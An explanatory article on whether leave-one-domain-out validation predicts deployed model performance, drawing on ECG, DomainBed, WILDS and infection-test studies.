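# Does leave-one-domain-out validation predict how models behave after deployment?

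## What leave-one-domain-out validation is

Leave-one-domain-out validation tests a machine-learning model on data from a source it was not trained on. A developer with data from several sources trains a model on all but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this until each source has been left out once. Machine-learning researchers call each source a domain, which can be a hospital, a city, a wildlife camera, a group of users or a whole dataset. Medical statisticians call the method internal-external cross-validation, and it also appears in papers as leave-source-out or leave-one-hospital-out validation. People often treat the resulting score as a forecast of how the model will do at the next hospital or in the next city, but researchers disagree about whether that is right.

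### A model sent to a fifth hospital

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) used 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources: three in China, one in the United States and one mostly in Germany. The researchers treated each source as a single domain, although some pool several hospitals. They trained models on four sources to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal sinus rhythm, then tested them on the fifth.

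In one round, the held-out source was Shandong Provincial Hospital. Its patients were about 50 years old on average, compared with 58 to 63 at the other sources. Its staff labelled recordings under the American Heart Association's scheme, while the other four sources used a different coding system, so the researchers needed two cardiologists to help translate one into the other. The four training sources also differed from each other. An abnormally slow heartbeat appears in about 38% of the recordings from the largest Chinese source and about 3% of the German ones.

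Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is later used on. *Domain Generalization*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), formally defines a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. Under this definition, two hospitals can be different domains because their patients or machines differ, because a disease is more common at one of them, or because their doctors would give the same recording different diagnoses.

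The differences can matter even if a person can't see them. Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the five sources a recording came from, given only the ECG and the patient's age and sex. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the largest source. A diagnostic model can use the same differences, and any accuracy it gains from them at the four hospitals it was trained on may not carry over to the fifth.

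### The procedure

With n domains, the developer does the following:

1. Set one domain aside.
2. Train a model on the other n − 1 domains, with the same settings and steps in every round.
3. Score that model on the domain set aside, without adapting it to the new data.
4. Repeat until each domain has been left out once, and average the n scores.
5. Train the final model on all n domains together.

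Write Sᵢ for the score on domain i of the model trained on every domain except i. The average is then

held-out-domain score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

where S may be accuracy or any other measure of performance. The plain average gives a small hospital the same weight as a large one. Some researchers instead pool all the predictions and compute one score from them, or combine the n scores with the statistical methods of meta-analysis.

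Each of the n scored models is trained on one domain fewer than the deployed model, so Leinonen and colleagues expect the average score to be somewhat too low, especially when there are few domains. A developer with three hospitals, for example, loses a third of the variety in the training data by holding one out. The developer cannot add folds to reduce this bias without finding more hospitals, because each fold is a domain.

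K-fold cross-validation, the usual way to test a model on limited data, resembles leave-one-domain-out validation but doesn't test the model on a new domain. The developer pools all the data, splits them at random into k equal parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. With four hospitals and k = 4, each part holds roughly a quarter of every hospital's patients, so the model is always tested on patients from hospitals it also trained on. Geras and Sutton (2013) point out in *Multiple-source cross-validation* that random splitting assumes the data points are exchangeable, meaning that it makes no difference which part each one lands in. This assumption doesn't hold for data from several sources.

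K-fold cross-validation and leave-one-domain-out validation both end with the same final model, trained on all the data, and differ only in the estimate they give of its performance. Leinonen and colleagues note that k-fold cross-validation suits hospitals that build a model together for their own use. Leaving a source out is suitable when the model will be used at a hospital that supplied no data.

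Leave-one-domain-out validation and a random split can give very different estimates of performance. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify 21 respiratory pathogens from routine records at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average AUC was 0.770 on a random split of the pooled data and 0.684 when each hospital was left out in turn. The gap was smaller in *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, a 2026 study of four hospitals in Bangladesh. Its model for predicting deaths had an AUC of 0.769 on its own training data, an even more lenient test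 than a random split, and 0.753 on hospitals left out.

### Choosing models, reporting benchmarks, forecasting

Developers put the method to three uses, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One use is model selection, in which a developer computes the held-out-domain score for each candidate algorithm or learning rate and keeps the highest scorer. The winning score is then no longer a fair estimate of performance, because the developer picked the winner partly for its luck on those particular domains. For developers who want both to select a model and to estimate its performance, Leinonen and colleagues recommend a nested design, in which one domain stays hidden for the final test while the developer runs leave-one-domain-out validation on the rest. Other nested designs take less computation. In *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis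 surgery*, a 2026 Norwegian study, the domains were the country's four regional health authorities plus its private hospitals, and the researchers tuned their machine-learning model afresh inside each of the five rounds.

Researchers also use leave-one-domain-out validation to report benchmark results, which compare training methods on shared datasets. They do this mainly in domain generalization, the research field that trains models on several domains to do well on an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the field's best-known testbed, DomainBed, which consists of seven image datasets.

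| Dataset | Domains | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 sets of handwritten digits, with different links between colour and label | 70,000 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 rotations of handwritten digits, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 |
| PACS | 4 styles: art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 |
| Office-Home | 4 styles: art, clip art, product pictures, real photographs | 15,588 |
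| Terra Incognita | 4 camera-trap locations | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from clip art to quick drawings | 586,575 |

DomainBed hides each domain in turn for the final test, so its results are leave-one-domain-out results in one sense. The models that enter the final test may still have been chosen in quite another way. Suppose that sketches are the hidden domain in PACS. A researcher with 20 candidate settings has to pick one of them using only art, cartoons and photos. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three rules for doing so:

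- Keep back a slice of each familiar domain (a fifth, in their experiments), pool the slices, and pick the model with the highest accuracy there.
- Run leave-one-domain-out validation among the three familiar domains, which takes three models per setting, then retrain the winner on all three.
- Pick by accuracy on sketches themselves. The authors call this rule an oracle and do not accept it as valid benchmarking, since it uses data from the test domain.

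In their headline comparison, ordinary training (minimising average error over all the pooled examples) beat the published results of specialised methods. They selected the models for this comparison using the pooled slices of data from the training domains, which is common in the field. A paper can therefore truthfully report "leave-one-domain-out" accuracy even if the researchers used no held-out domain to choose their models. This is easy to miss because the term is used in more than one way. Zhou and colleagues, for example, use it both for the rule that sets up the final test and for one way of selecting models. A reader who wants to know whether held-out domains are good guides for choosing a model has to check which selection rule the researchers used.

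Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) introduced the other standard benchmark, *WILDS*. They argued that shifts such as recolouring digits, or testing on photos after training on cartoons, rarely resemble those in deployment, so they collected ten datasets with shifts from real applications. The domains include 5 hospitals that supplied slides of lymph-node tissue, 323 camera traps, satellite images from different years and regions, product reviewers, and code repositories. Some of the datasets have thousands of domains, whereas those in DomainBed have at most six.

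WILDS mostly does not rotate which domain is held out. Its splits are fixed, so everyone tests on tissue slides from the same hospital, and the results reflect that hospital's peculiarities as well as the merits of the method. For their own experiments, Koh and colleagues chose models using a separate validation set from unfamiliar domains, such as photos from cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. They included only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance. This makes WILDS a good place to look for better training methods, but the size of its drops can't be assumed typical of deployment in general.

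Forecasting is the use with the most at stake. A hospital manager or regulator wants to know how a particular model will perform at a particular site, rather than which algorithm wins on PACS. Checking such a forecast requires another domain that was not used to make it. Using ECG data from five sources, Leinonen and colleagues ran leave-one-source-out validation within four sources to get a forecast, trained the final model on all four, tested it on the fifth, and subtracted the result from the forecast. They repeated this with each source as the test set. The errors averaged close to zero but varied widely from source to source.

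Even this kind of test is easier for a model than real deployment. The researchers kept only diagnoses that appear at least 50 times in each of at least four sources, and they dropped a sixth collection, from St Petersburg, because its 74 half-hour recordings were so unlike the rest. The people who prepared the data had already seen the fifth source, which was held out from the model. I suspect this sort of reason is why Hu and colleagues call their own leave-one-hospital-out test only "quasi-external," though they do not say so explicitly.

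*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes external validation as testing an existing model on a different sample of data, ideally one that represents the people the model is meant for.

### Level, ranking and limit

To say that a held-out-domain score "predicts" performance can mean several things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

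The score might predict the level of performance. In that case, a model that averages an AUC of 0.80 across left-out hospitals should reach about 0.80 at the next one. A manager needs this kind of prediction to decide whether a model is good enough to use.

Leave-one-domain-out validation might instead predict the ranking of models. Suppose model A averages 0.80 in validation and model B 0.76, and at the new hospital they score 0.70 and 0.66. Both forecasts were 0.10 too high, but A was still the better model. When two models have nearly equal scores, both forecasts can be almost exact and the order still wrong.

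An average score does not set a lower limit on how well a model will do in a new domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ordinary training on DomainNet, accuracy averaged 41%, but it was 61% on photographs and 13% on quick drawings. For this reason, Collins and colleagues recommend leave-one-domain-out validation chiefly as a way to see how performance varies between hospitals. Some benchmarks report a low score instead of the mean. For example, WILDS uses the worst region for its land-use images and the 10th percentile of users for its product reviews.

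A fifth hospital could score lower than any of the first four. Even if it resembled them as closely as they resemble one another, it would have roughly one chance in five of scoring lowest, and it may resemble them less. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that choosing models by leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that past and future domains come from a single larger population of domains, and that the goal is good average performance over that population. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of heart-risk models, warns that leaving centres out gives no guarantee for care settings or populations missing from the dataset.

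The difference between an average and a limit matters most where failures do serious harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers developed safety cases for safety-critical systems, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted them for advanced AI models.

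Researchers hold four main views on how well a held-out-domain score predicts a model's behaviour after deployment. Some regard it as the best available forecast of performance at a new site. Others think accuracy on data from the training domains predicts that performance about as well. A third group wants tests that copy the intended deployment, regardless of which domains are available. A fourth argues that results on past domains are weak evidence of how a model will behave when an attacker searches for its weak points, or when the model can recognise a test.

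## The view that held-out domains forecast performance at new sites

People who trust the held-out-domain score as a forecast point out that each round of validation tests the model as it will be used, at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. They think this match matters more than anything else about the test. They claim that the forecast is centred on roughly the right value, not that it is precise. A random split of pooled data, they say, gives a score that is too high however many patients the developer adds.

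Part of the case for this view is a mathematical argument that depends on an assumption about where domains come from. The rest is evidence from researchers who used held-out domains to forecast performance at new sites and then checked the forecasts.

### One population of domains

Tests at earlier hospitals can help predict a model's performance at the next one only if we assume some mathematical link between the hospitals. Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed such a link in their 2011 paper *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, using an example from blood testing.

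A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a blood sample. To look for leukaemia in the results, pathologists first have to pick out the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, by drawing boundaries by hand on a series of scatter plots. Blanchard and his co-authors wanted software to do this for a new patient, using data from past patients whose cells an expert had already sorted. Cells look different from patient to patient, for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is a domain. But some tendencies hold for all patients. Lymphocytes, for example, have low "side-scatter" readings and high levels of a marker called CD45. The authors therefore think it reasonable to assume that all patients come from one underlying population.

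Formally, the data arise in two stages:

1. Each domain, as a probability distribution P over inputs and labels, is an independent draw from a population of such distributions.
2. The examples in a domain are independent draws from its P.

The future domain is one more draw from the same population. A good classifier f is one with a low average error over both stages:

expected error = average over domains P of [ average over examples (x, y) in P of loss(f(x), y) ]

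In the authors' own version, the classifier may also use the new patient's unlabelled cells, which leave-one-domain-out validation normally doesn't allow.

The assumption allows hospitals to differ a great deal, as long as the next one differs from the earlier ones in the same sort of way that they differ from each other. A steady trend would violate the assumption, and so would a selection effect, for example if only large teaching hospitals share their data and small rural ones buy the model.

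Blanchard and colleagues tested their method on blood from 35 healthy people, training on ten and testing on the other 25. A classifier trained on the pooled cells misclassified 1.41% of cells in the training data and 2.32% in the new people. Their more elaborate method misclassified 1.32% and 2.29%. The error rates differ many times more between the training data and the new people than between the two methods. Some of that increase on new people would appear even without a change of domain, because classifiers nearly always do best on the examples they were fitted to.

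### Why the average is centred on the right value

Geras and Sutton, in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, start from the same assumption and work out what the held-out-domain score estimates. Let D₁, …, Dₙ be the data from n hospitals, and write score(T, D) for the score on data D of a model trained on data T. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The hospitals are independent draws from one population, so it makes no difference which of them the developer calls number 1 and which number n.
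2. Every round of the procedure therefore has the same expected score. Leaving out D₁ gives, on average over all the hospitals the developer might have drawn, the same result as leaving out Dₙ.
3. An average of n quantities with the same expected value also has that expected value. This is true even if the quantities are correlated, as they are here, since any two rounds share most of their training data.
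4. The expected held-out-domain score is therefore the expected value of score(D₁ … Dₙ₋₁, Dₙ). In this expression Dₙ is a draw from the population that played no part in training, which is what a new hospital is.

The held-out-domain score is thus an unbiased estimate of how a model trained on n − 1 hospitals will do at a new one. The final model is trained on all n, and the extra hospital usually helps, so the score is usually slightly low for that model. The proof doesn't guarantee that the extra hospital helps, however. A hospital with careless labels could make the final model worse, and the score would then be too high.

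By the same reasoning, k-fold cross-validation estimates the expected score for a new patient at a hospital already in the dataset. Adding more patients from those hospitals makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still does not apply to new hospitals.

Geras and Sutton tested this view on Amazon reviews from ten product categories, treating each category as a domain. Each category had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and a simple classifier was trained to tell them apart. In each of 200 trials, they drew a few categories at random and set one aside as the new domain. They then estimated the classifier's error from the remaining categories with two kinds of cross-validation, one that split the reviews at random and one that left out whole categories, and compared both estimates with the real error on the category set aside. Random splitting underestimated the error, while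 leaving categories out overestimated it slightly and came closer to the true error as the number of categories or reviews grew. The leave-out estimates varied more between trials, but by the same order of magnitude.

A forecasting method is unbiased if its errors average to zero over many repetitions of the whole exercise, with new hospitals each time. A method whose forecasts are 0.10 too high half the time and 0.10 too low the other half is unbiased, even though every forecast is wrong by 0.10. Geras and Sutton also prove that no unbiased estimate of the score's variance exists, so any error bar on the score needs further assumptions.

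Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, make two objections to this analysis. The first is that it assumes every source has the same number of examples, which they call too restrictive and sometimes unrealistic. I don't think this objection weakens the analysis much. If hospital size is another property that varies across the population, the hospitals are still interchangeable and the four steps still work. The result then describes the average hospital rather than the average patient, though someone responsible for a whole health system might prefer a result for the average patient.

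Afendras and Markatou illustrate their other objection with an example. Three sources produce measurements centred on −2, 0 and 2, each with a variance of 1, and the model predicts that the next measurement will equal the average of its training data. With ten measurements from each source, leaving out the middle source gives an expected squared error of 1.05, because the two outer sources average out to 0. Leaving out either outer source gives 10.05. The error for the middle source would still be 1.05 if the outer two were centred on −500 and 500, which they regard as a defect in the definition. They propose training on one source at a time, and they take the new measurement from one of the sources already in the data. A hospital buying a model trained on pooled data from elsewhere is in a different situation. Their example does show that an average can be a poor guide to the error at any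 single site, since the mean of the three errors is 7.05 and no source has an error near that.

Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) show in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* that random splits can give very inaccurate performance estimates. They describe a researcher who takes healthy volunteers from a public dataset and adds cancer patients from their own laboratory. A classifier can then separate the two groups just by telling the laboratories apart. To measure the effect, they took real gene-activity data, assigned the samples at random to two groups, and added artificial laboratory differences. In some of these datasets, no gene differed between the groups, so no classifier could do better than chance on new data. For these datasets, cross-validation was approximately unbiased only when laboratory and group were completely unrelated. When they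 were related, a standard correction for laboratory differences did not remove the bias. When some genes did differ between the groups, cross-validation was a usable guide as long as the link between laboratory and group was not too strong.

Holding out whole laboratories stops a model from raising its validation score by recognising them, but it can't fix a dataset like the researcher's. If one laboratory supplied all the patients and another all the volunteers, leaving out either removes a whole group from the training data. If many laboratories each supplied only one group, the model can be trained, but the held-out laboratory can't have its own AUC, because an AUC compares the two groups.

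### Internal-external cross-validation

Medical statisticians were using the method well before these proofs. *Construction and validation of a prognostic model across several studies* (Royston, Parmar and Sylvester, 2004) applied it to bladder cancer, leaving out one study at a time. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* (Ahmed, Debray and colleagues, 2014) recommended it under the name internal-external cross-validation. That paper reviewed 15 articles, published between 1994 and 2008, in which risk models were built from the pooled patient records of several studies. In most, the model was tested only on the data used to build it. Two used different data for testing, one of them by rotating the omitted study.

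The medical case for the method rests partly on the expense of patient data. A developer who sets aside a group of hospitals for a single test can't use their data to build the model. Internal-external cross-validation uses every hospital for both building and testing, so Collins and colleagues prefer it to a one-off geographical split, which they consider less efficient and less informative. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a set of reporting guidelines, gives an example in which researchers used the method to compare ways of predicting heart failure in 871,687 people from 225 English general practices.

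Some medical studies also build the population assumption into their statistics. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* combines the scores from its five left-out groups by random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the true performance in each group as a draw from a common distribution.

Clinicians usually want to forecast more than an AUC. Suppose a model is developed at hospitals where 10% of patients die, then used at one where 5% die. It may rank patients as well as before but give nearly all of them about double their true risk. The AUC won't reveal this, because it depends only on the ranking. Medical statisticians therefore also check calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, in each study they leave out. Poor calibration is a common weakness, and ten of the 15 models that Ahmed and colleagues reviewed did not account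 for differences in baseline risk between studies.

### Five sources of heart recordings, each in turn the new one

The ECG study by Leinonen and colleagues is the most direct check of the forecast, because each forecast can be compared with a result from a source that was not used to make it. They tested four kinds of model. Two were neural networks, a residual network (ResNet) and a transformer, based on leading entries in a 2020 ECG competition. The other two, logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), used 22 features such as heart-rate variability, age and sex.

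For each model and each source, the researchers used the other four sources to forecast the model's AUC at the new source, once by leaving sources out and once by random four-fold cross-validation. They subtracted the final model's actual AUC there from each forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the five errors for each model, along with the root-mean-square error, which combines the two as √(mean² + SD²). The researchers used macro AUC, which averages the AUCs for each diagnosis so that a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one.

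| Model | Forecast | Mean error | SD of errors | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Four-fold | +0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 |
| ResNet | Leave-source-out | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | Four-fold | +0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| Transformer | Leave-source-out | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | Four-fold | +0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Logistic regression | Leave-source-out | +0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
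| XGBoost | Four-fold | +0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| XGBoost | Leave-source-out | +0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Four-fold cross-validation was too optimistic for all four models, by 0.04 to 0.11 on average. Leaving sources out gave mean errors between −0.03 and +0.004, which fits the theory that they should be close to zero and, if anything, pessimistic. Five errors per model are few for measuring a bias, but the two methods differed in the same direction every time.

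Individual forecasts were much less accurate than these averages. If a developer forecasts an AUC of 0.80 for the XGBoost model at a new hospital, an error of one standard deviation means the actual AUC is about 0.77 or 0.83, which is probably close enough for planning. For the ResNet, the same forecast could mean an AUC of about 0.66 or 0.94, and a model at the low end would be much less useful than one at the high end.

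Leaving sources out also reduced the total error by very different amounts, about two thirds for XGBoost but only from 0.048 to 0.045 for the transformer. For three of the four models, the four-fold errors were less scattered, but their centre was too high. Subtracting the same amount from every random-split result would not fix this, because the right amount was 0.04 for one model and 0.11 for another. A developer can only find that amount by testing on held-out sources.

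Leinonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with "micro" AUC, which pools the predictions for all diagnoses before calculating one figure. Forecasts from four-fold cross-validation were too high by 0.06 to 0.18 on average. Forecasts from leaving sources out had mean errors between −0.02 and +0.01, with standard deviations from 0.06 to 0.14. This time the forecasts for logistic regression were the most scattered and those for the ResNet were in the middle, so the results don't support a general rule about which kinds of model are easier to forecast.

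When data come from a single source, there is no other source to leave out. For this case, the researchers ran five-fold cross-validation within each source and tested the resulting model on the other four. The cross-validation estimate was too high on average in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and training source, by up to 0.13 in macro-AUC. A developer with data from only one hospital cannot detect this error from that data alone.

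One result from these single-source tests suggests that it is hard to judge in advance which hospital will be difficult. Models trained on any of the other sources got their best external results at Shandong Provincial Hospital, even though it seemed the least similar, with the youngest patients and a different labelling scheme. The way the researchers prepared the data may partly explain this. Shandong's abnormal recordings had no label for normal sinus rhythm, so the researchers filled it in with a model trained on the labels from the other four sources. This makes Shandong's labels agree with the others more than an independent hospital's would, but only for one label out of 17.

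Two other features of the study affect how widely its results apply. The researchers did not tune the settings of their neural networks, so they could not have inflated the forecasts by choosing settings that scored well by chance. Product developers do tune, and their forecasts may be higher. The three Chinese sources also supply over 70% of the recordings, and when one of them was the "new" source, the training data still included the other two. The study is therefore better evidence about a new hospital in a country already in the training data than about a new country.

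### An infection test, from 18 studies to 22 emergency departments

In the ECG study, the researchers already had the data from the new hospitals. With a blood test for infection, the developers could check their forecast in patients recruited separately, and later in a commercial product.

Doctors often can't tell at first whether a very ill patient has a bacterial infection, a viral one or neither, and many give antibiotics to be safe. The company Inflammatix set out to distinguish the three from the patient's immune response, using the activity of 29 genes in the blood. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* (Mayhew, Buturovic and colleagues, 2020) describes the company's first classifier, which was trained on 1,069 samples from 18 earlier studies. The samples came from countries including Spain, Thailand, Australia and the United States,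 and were measured on several makes of laboratory equipment.

The researchers first compared ways of choosing a model. They divided the 18 studies into three groups, ranked candidate models using two of the groups, and tested the top 50 on the third. They ranked the models once by five-fold cross-validation and once by leaving out one study at a time. The five-fold scores fell substantially on the third group, where some of the top-ranked models did worse than chance. The leave-one-study-out scores fell much less, and that method usually picked better models, although DomainBed's image experiments suggest the opposite about model selection. The researchers then used leave-one-study-out validation on all 18 studies to choose their final model, a small neural network. Its AUC was 0.92 for telling bacterial infection from everything else and 0.92 for viral infection.

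The developers fixed the network's weights and applied it to patients from an intensive care unit at Stanford. They had not trained it on patients from that hospital or on patient samples measured with the same technology, though they had aligned the older data to that technology using blood from 40 healthy people. Among the 109 patients on whose diagnosis three doctors agreed, the AUC was 0.86 for bacterial infection, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.93, and 0.85 for viral infection. Among the 70 who joined the study within 36 hours of admission, the figures were 0.92 and 0.91.

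Mayhew and colleagues regard the match in the early group as a sign of little or no overfitting. It made sense to look at early patients, because the test is meant for use when doctors first suspect an infection and the training samples were taken within 24 hours of that point. But the group had only 70 patients, and the interval for bacterial infection runs from 0.83 to 0.99. The forecast of 0.92 was also the highest score in a search over many models, so some shortfall was to be expected. The model's AUC for recognising patients with no infection, however, exceeded its forecast of 0.78, reaching 0.82 in the 109 patients and 0.86 in the early group.

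Eleven of the 18 studies contained only one kind of patient, such as people with septic shock from bacteria or outpatients with respiratory viruses, so nobody can calculate an AUC within them. The 0.92 must therefore depend heavily on comparisons between patients in different studies. After deployment, the test would instead have to distinguish between patients who arrive at the same hospital on the same night, which is probably harder than distinguishing a patient with septic shock in a French intensive care unit from an American outpatient with a mild virus.

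A doctor using the test would care about more than the AUC. Mayhew and colleagues divided the bacterial scores into quarters and calculated how much more common a top-quarter score was among patients with a bacterial infection than among the rest. It was 40 times as common in leave-one-study-out validation, about 7 times at Stanford, and 10 times in the early group. So even where the AUC matched its forecast almost exactly, a high score was much weaker evidence of bacterial infection than the validation had suggested. The cutoff for the top quarter depends on the mix of patients, which may explain some of the drop.

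The commercial product that followed, TriVerity, uses the same 29 genes but a later classifier and a new instrument. *Development of Machine Learning Classifiers for Blood-based Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Buturović, Mayhew and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built the classifier. The instrument was not usable for most of the six years of development, so they trained almost entirely on older data from other machines. They tuned the classifiers by five-fold cross-validation and kept all the samples from any one study in the same fold. This is leave-one-domain-out validation with several domains left out at a time. They also rejected any classifier that gave clearly different answers when two machines measured the same blood. They trained the final version on all their pooled data, so they had none left to test it on.

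Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested that version in a trial at 22 emergency departments in the United States and Europe, reported in *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis*. Among the 729 patients whose diagnosis was clear to the doctors who reviewed the cases afterwards, the AUC was 0.83 for bacterial infection and 0.91 for viral infection. Among all 1,222 patients with a valid result, including those with an uncertain diagnosis, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.83.

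| Classifier and test | Patients or samples | Bacterial AUC | Viral AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, leave-one-study-out | 1,069 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| First version, Stanford, agreed diagnosis | 109 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| First version, Stanford, early patients | 70 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| TriVerity trial, clear diagnosis | 729 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| TriVerity trial, all patients | 1,222 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

It isn't obvious which of the trial's two sets of figures is fairer. The lower figures are closer to emergency doctors' daily work, because doctors also have to treat patients with uncertain diagnoses. But some of those diagnoses are probably wrong, in which case a correct test result counts as a mistake.

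Only the step from the 18 studies to Stanford tests a held-out-domain forecast on the classifier it was made for. The trial tested a different classifier on a different instrument, so the fall from 0.92 to 0.83 doesn't measure the error of the 2020 forecast. Buturović and colleagues also didn't publish a forecast in the same terms as the trial's results. Their internal figure for diagnosis, 0.83, combines all three classes. Their figure for predicting severe illness, 0.77, can't be compared directly with the trial's 0.78 because the definitions differ. During development, "severe" meant death within 30 days, while in the trial it meant needing intensive-care treatment such as a ventilator within seven days.

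Inflammatix employees co-wrote all three papers, and the company had a commercial interest in good results. The studies had some safeguards against bias. At Stanford, for example, the technicians who measured the samples did not know what had happened to the patients, and the doctors who settled the diagnoses did not see the gene data. The trial also differed from everyday use because an emergency department would normally test fresh blood, whereas 933 of the trial's 1,222 samples were frozen ones from a bank, according to Innolitics, a third-party site that summarizes devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

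## The view that accuracy on familiar data predicts as well

Leave-one-domain-out validation takes a lot of computation. A developer with data from 18 studies has to train 18 models to score one candidate, but only one model if they instead hold out some patients from every study. Holding out patients this way measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new examples from the domains in the training data. Some researchers think this is usually a good enough guide to out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on examples from other domains.

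Supporters of this view mainly claim that accuracy on familiar data predicts how models will rank in a new domain. If the model with the best in-distribution accuracy is nearly always the best one at a new hospital too, a developer can choose it without leaving any hospital out. They don't claim that accuracy will be the same in both settings. It usually drops in a new domain, and in the ECG study, random splits gave forecasts that were too high for every kind of model.

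### Three ways to choose a model on DomainBed

The DomainBed experiment by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz is the best-known evidence for this view. The figures below come from the July 2020 preprint, not the version published at ICLR in 2021.

The experiment compared ordinary training with eight methods designed or adapted for unseen domains. One, invariant risk minimization, learns features for which the same final classifier works best in every domain. Another, Mixup, trains on blends of images from different domains. For each algorithm and each hidden domain, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings. They chose among the 20 using each of the three selection rules: pooled slices of the familiar domains, leave-one-domain-out validation among those domains, and the oracle, which uses the hidden domain itself. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training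 45,900 networks in total.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of ordinary training on the hidden domains. The last row is recalculated from the rows above.

| Dataset | Choice on familiar domains | Choice by leave-one-domain-out | Choice on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
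| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average of all seven | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 69.5 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

Choosing models by their accuracy on familiar domains beat leave-one-domain-out validation by an average of 3.2 points across seven datasets. One synthetic dataset, Colored MNIST, accounts for about 2.5 of those points (17.8 / 7), and without it the average gap is 0.8 points.

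The small gap that remains usually goes against leave-one-domain-out validation. Across the nine algorithms and the six other datasets, it gave lower accuracy than the other rule in 38 of 54 comparisons, higher in 8, and the same in 8. On PACS it did worse for all nine algorithms. The comparisons share datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 54 independent trials would be, but they give little reason to think that leaving domains out helped.

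Changing the algorithm made even less difference. Under any given selection rule, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong results of ordinary training to a larger network, random changes to the training images (such as cropping and recolouring), careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more data. Most of these are standard ways to raise in-distribution accuracy, and they raised accuracy on the hidden domains too.

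Even so, the paper doesn't conclude that familiar domains are the right place to tune a model. The oracle rule did about two points better, so the 20 candidates often included a better model than the one either legitimate rule chose. The difference was 5.5 points on Terra Incognita and larger still for invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST, where the oracle choice reached 70.2%, compared with 51.8% for the choice on familiar domains and 36.3% for leave-one-domain-out. However, the oracle rule was limited to the final version of each network, and on Office-Home it did slightly worse than choosing on familiar domains.

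### Why leaving a domain out can choose worse

Leave-one-domain-out validation could choose worse models even though it tests what the developer cares about, partly because its training sets are smaller. If sketches are the hidden domain in PACS, each validation model trains on only two of the three familiar styles, and the settings that work best with two styles may not work best with three.

Each candidate's score is also an average over only three folds, so a candidate can rank first because it happened to do well on cartoons.

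Retraining after leave-one-domain-out validation adds more randomness. Developers train a new network with the settings that scored best, and two networks with identical settings can behave quite differently in a new domain. When developers instead select a network by its accuracy on familiar domains, they can keep the one they scored.

In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, and the digits are coloured so that colour is a clue to the answer. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) explains that the clue points the same way in two of the domains, called +90% and +80%, and the opposite way in the third, called −90%. A model that relies on colour therefore fails badly in the third.

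When the +80% domain is hidden, only two familiar domains are left, so each validation model is trained on one and tested on the other, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. A network that relies on colour alone scores about 10%, while one that has learned nothing scores about 50% by guessing. Leave-one-domain-out validation therefore favours settings under which networks learn little, and the developer retrains with those settings.

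The averages fit this explanation. If the final model scores about 10% when the −90% domain is hidden, an average of 52.0% over the three domains means it scores about 73% on the other two, and an average of 34.2% means about 46%, which is no better than guessing. Few developers have only two familiar domains that contradict each other this strongly, so the Colored MNIST result is a poor reason to avoid the method when the data come from ten hospitals.

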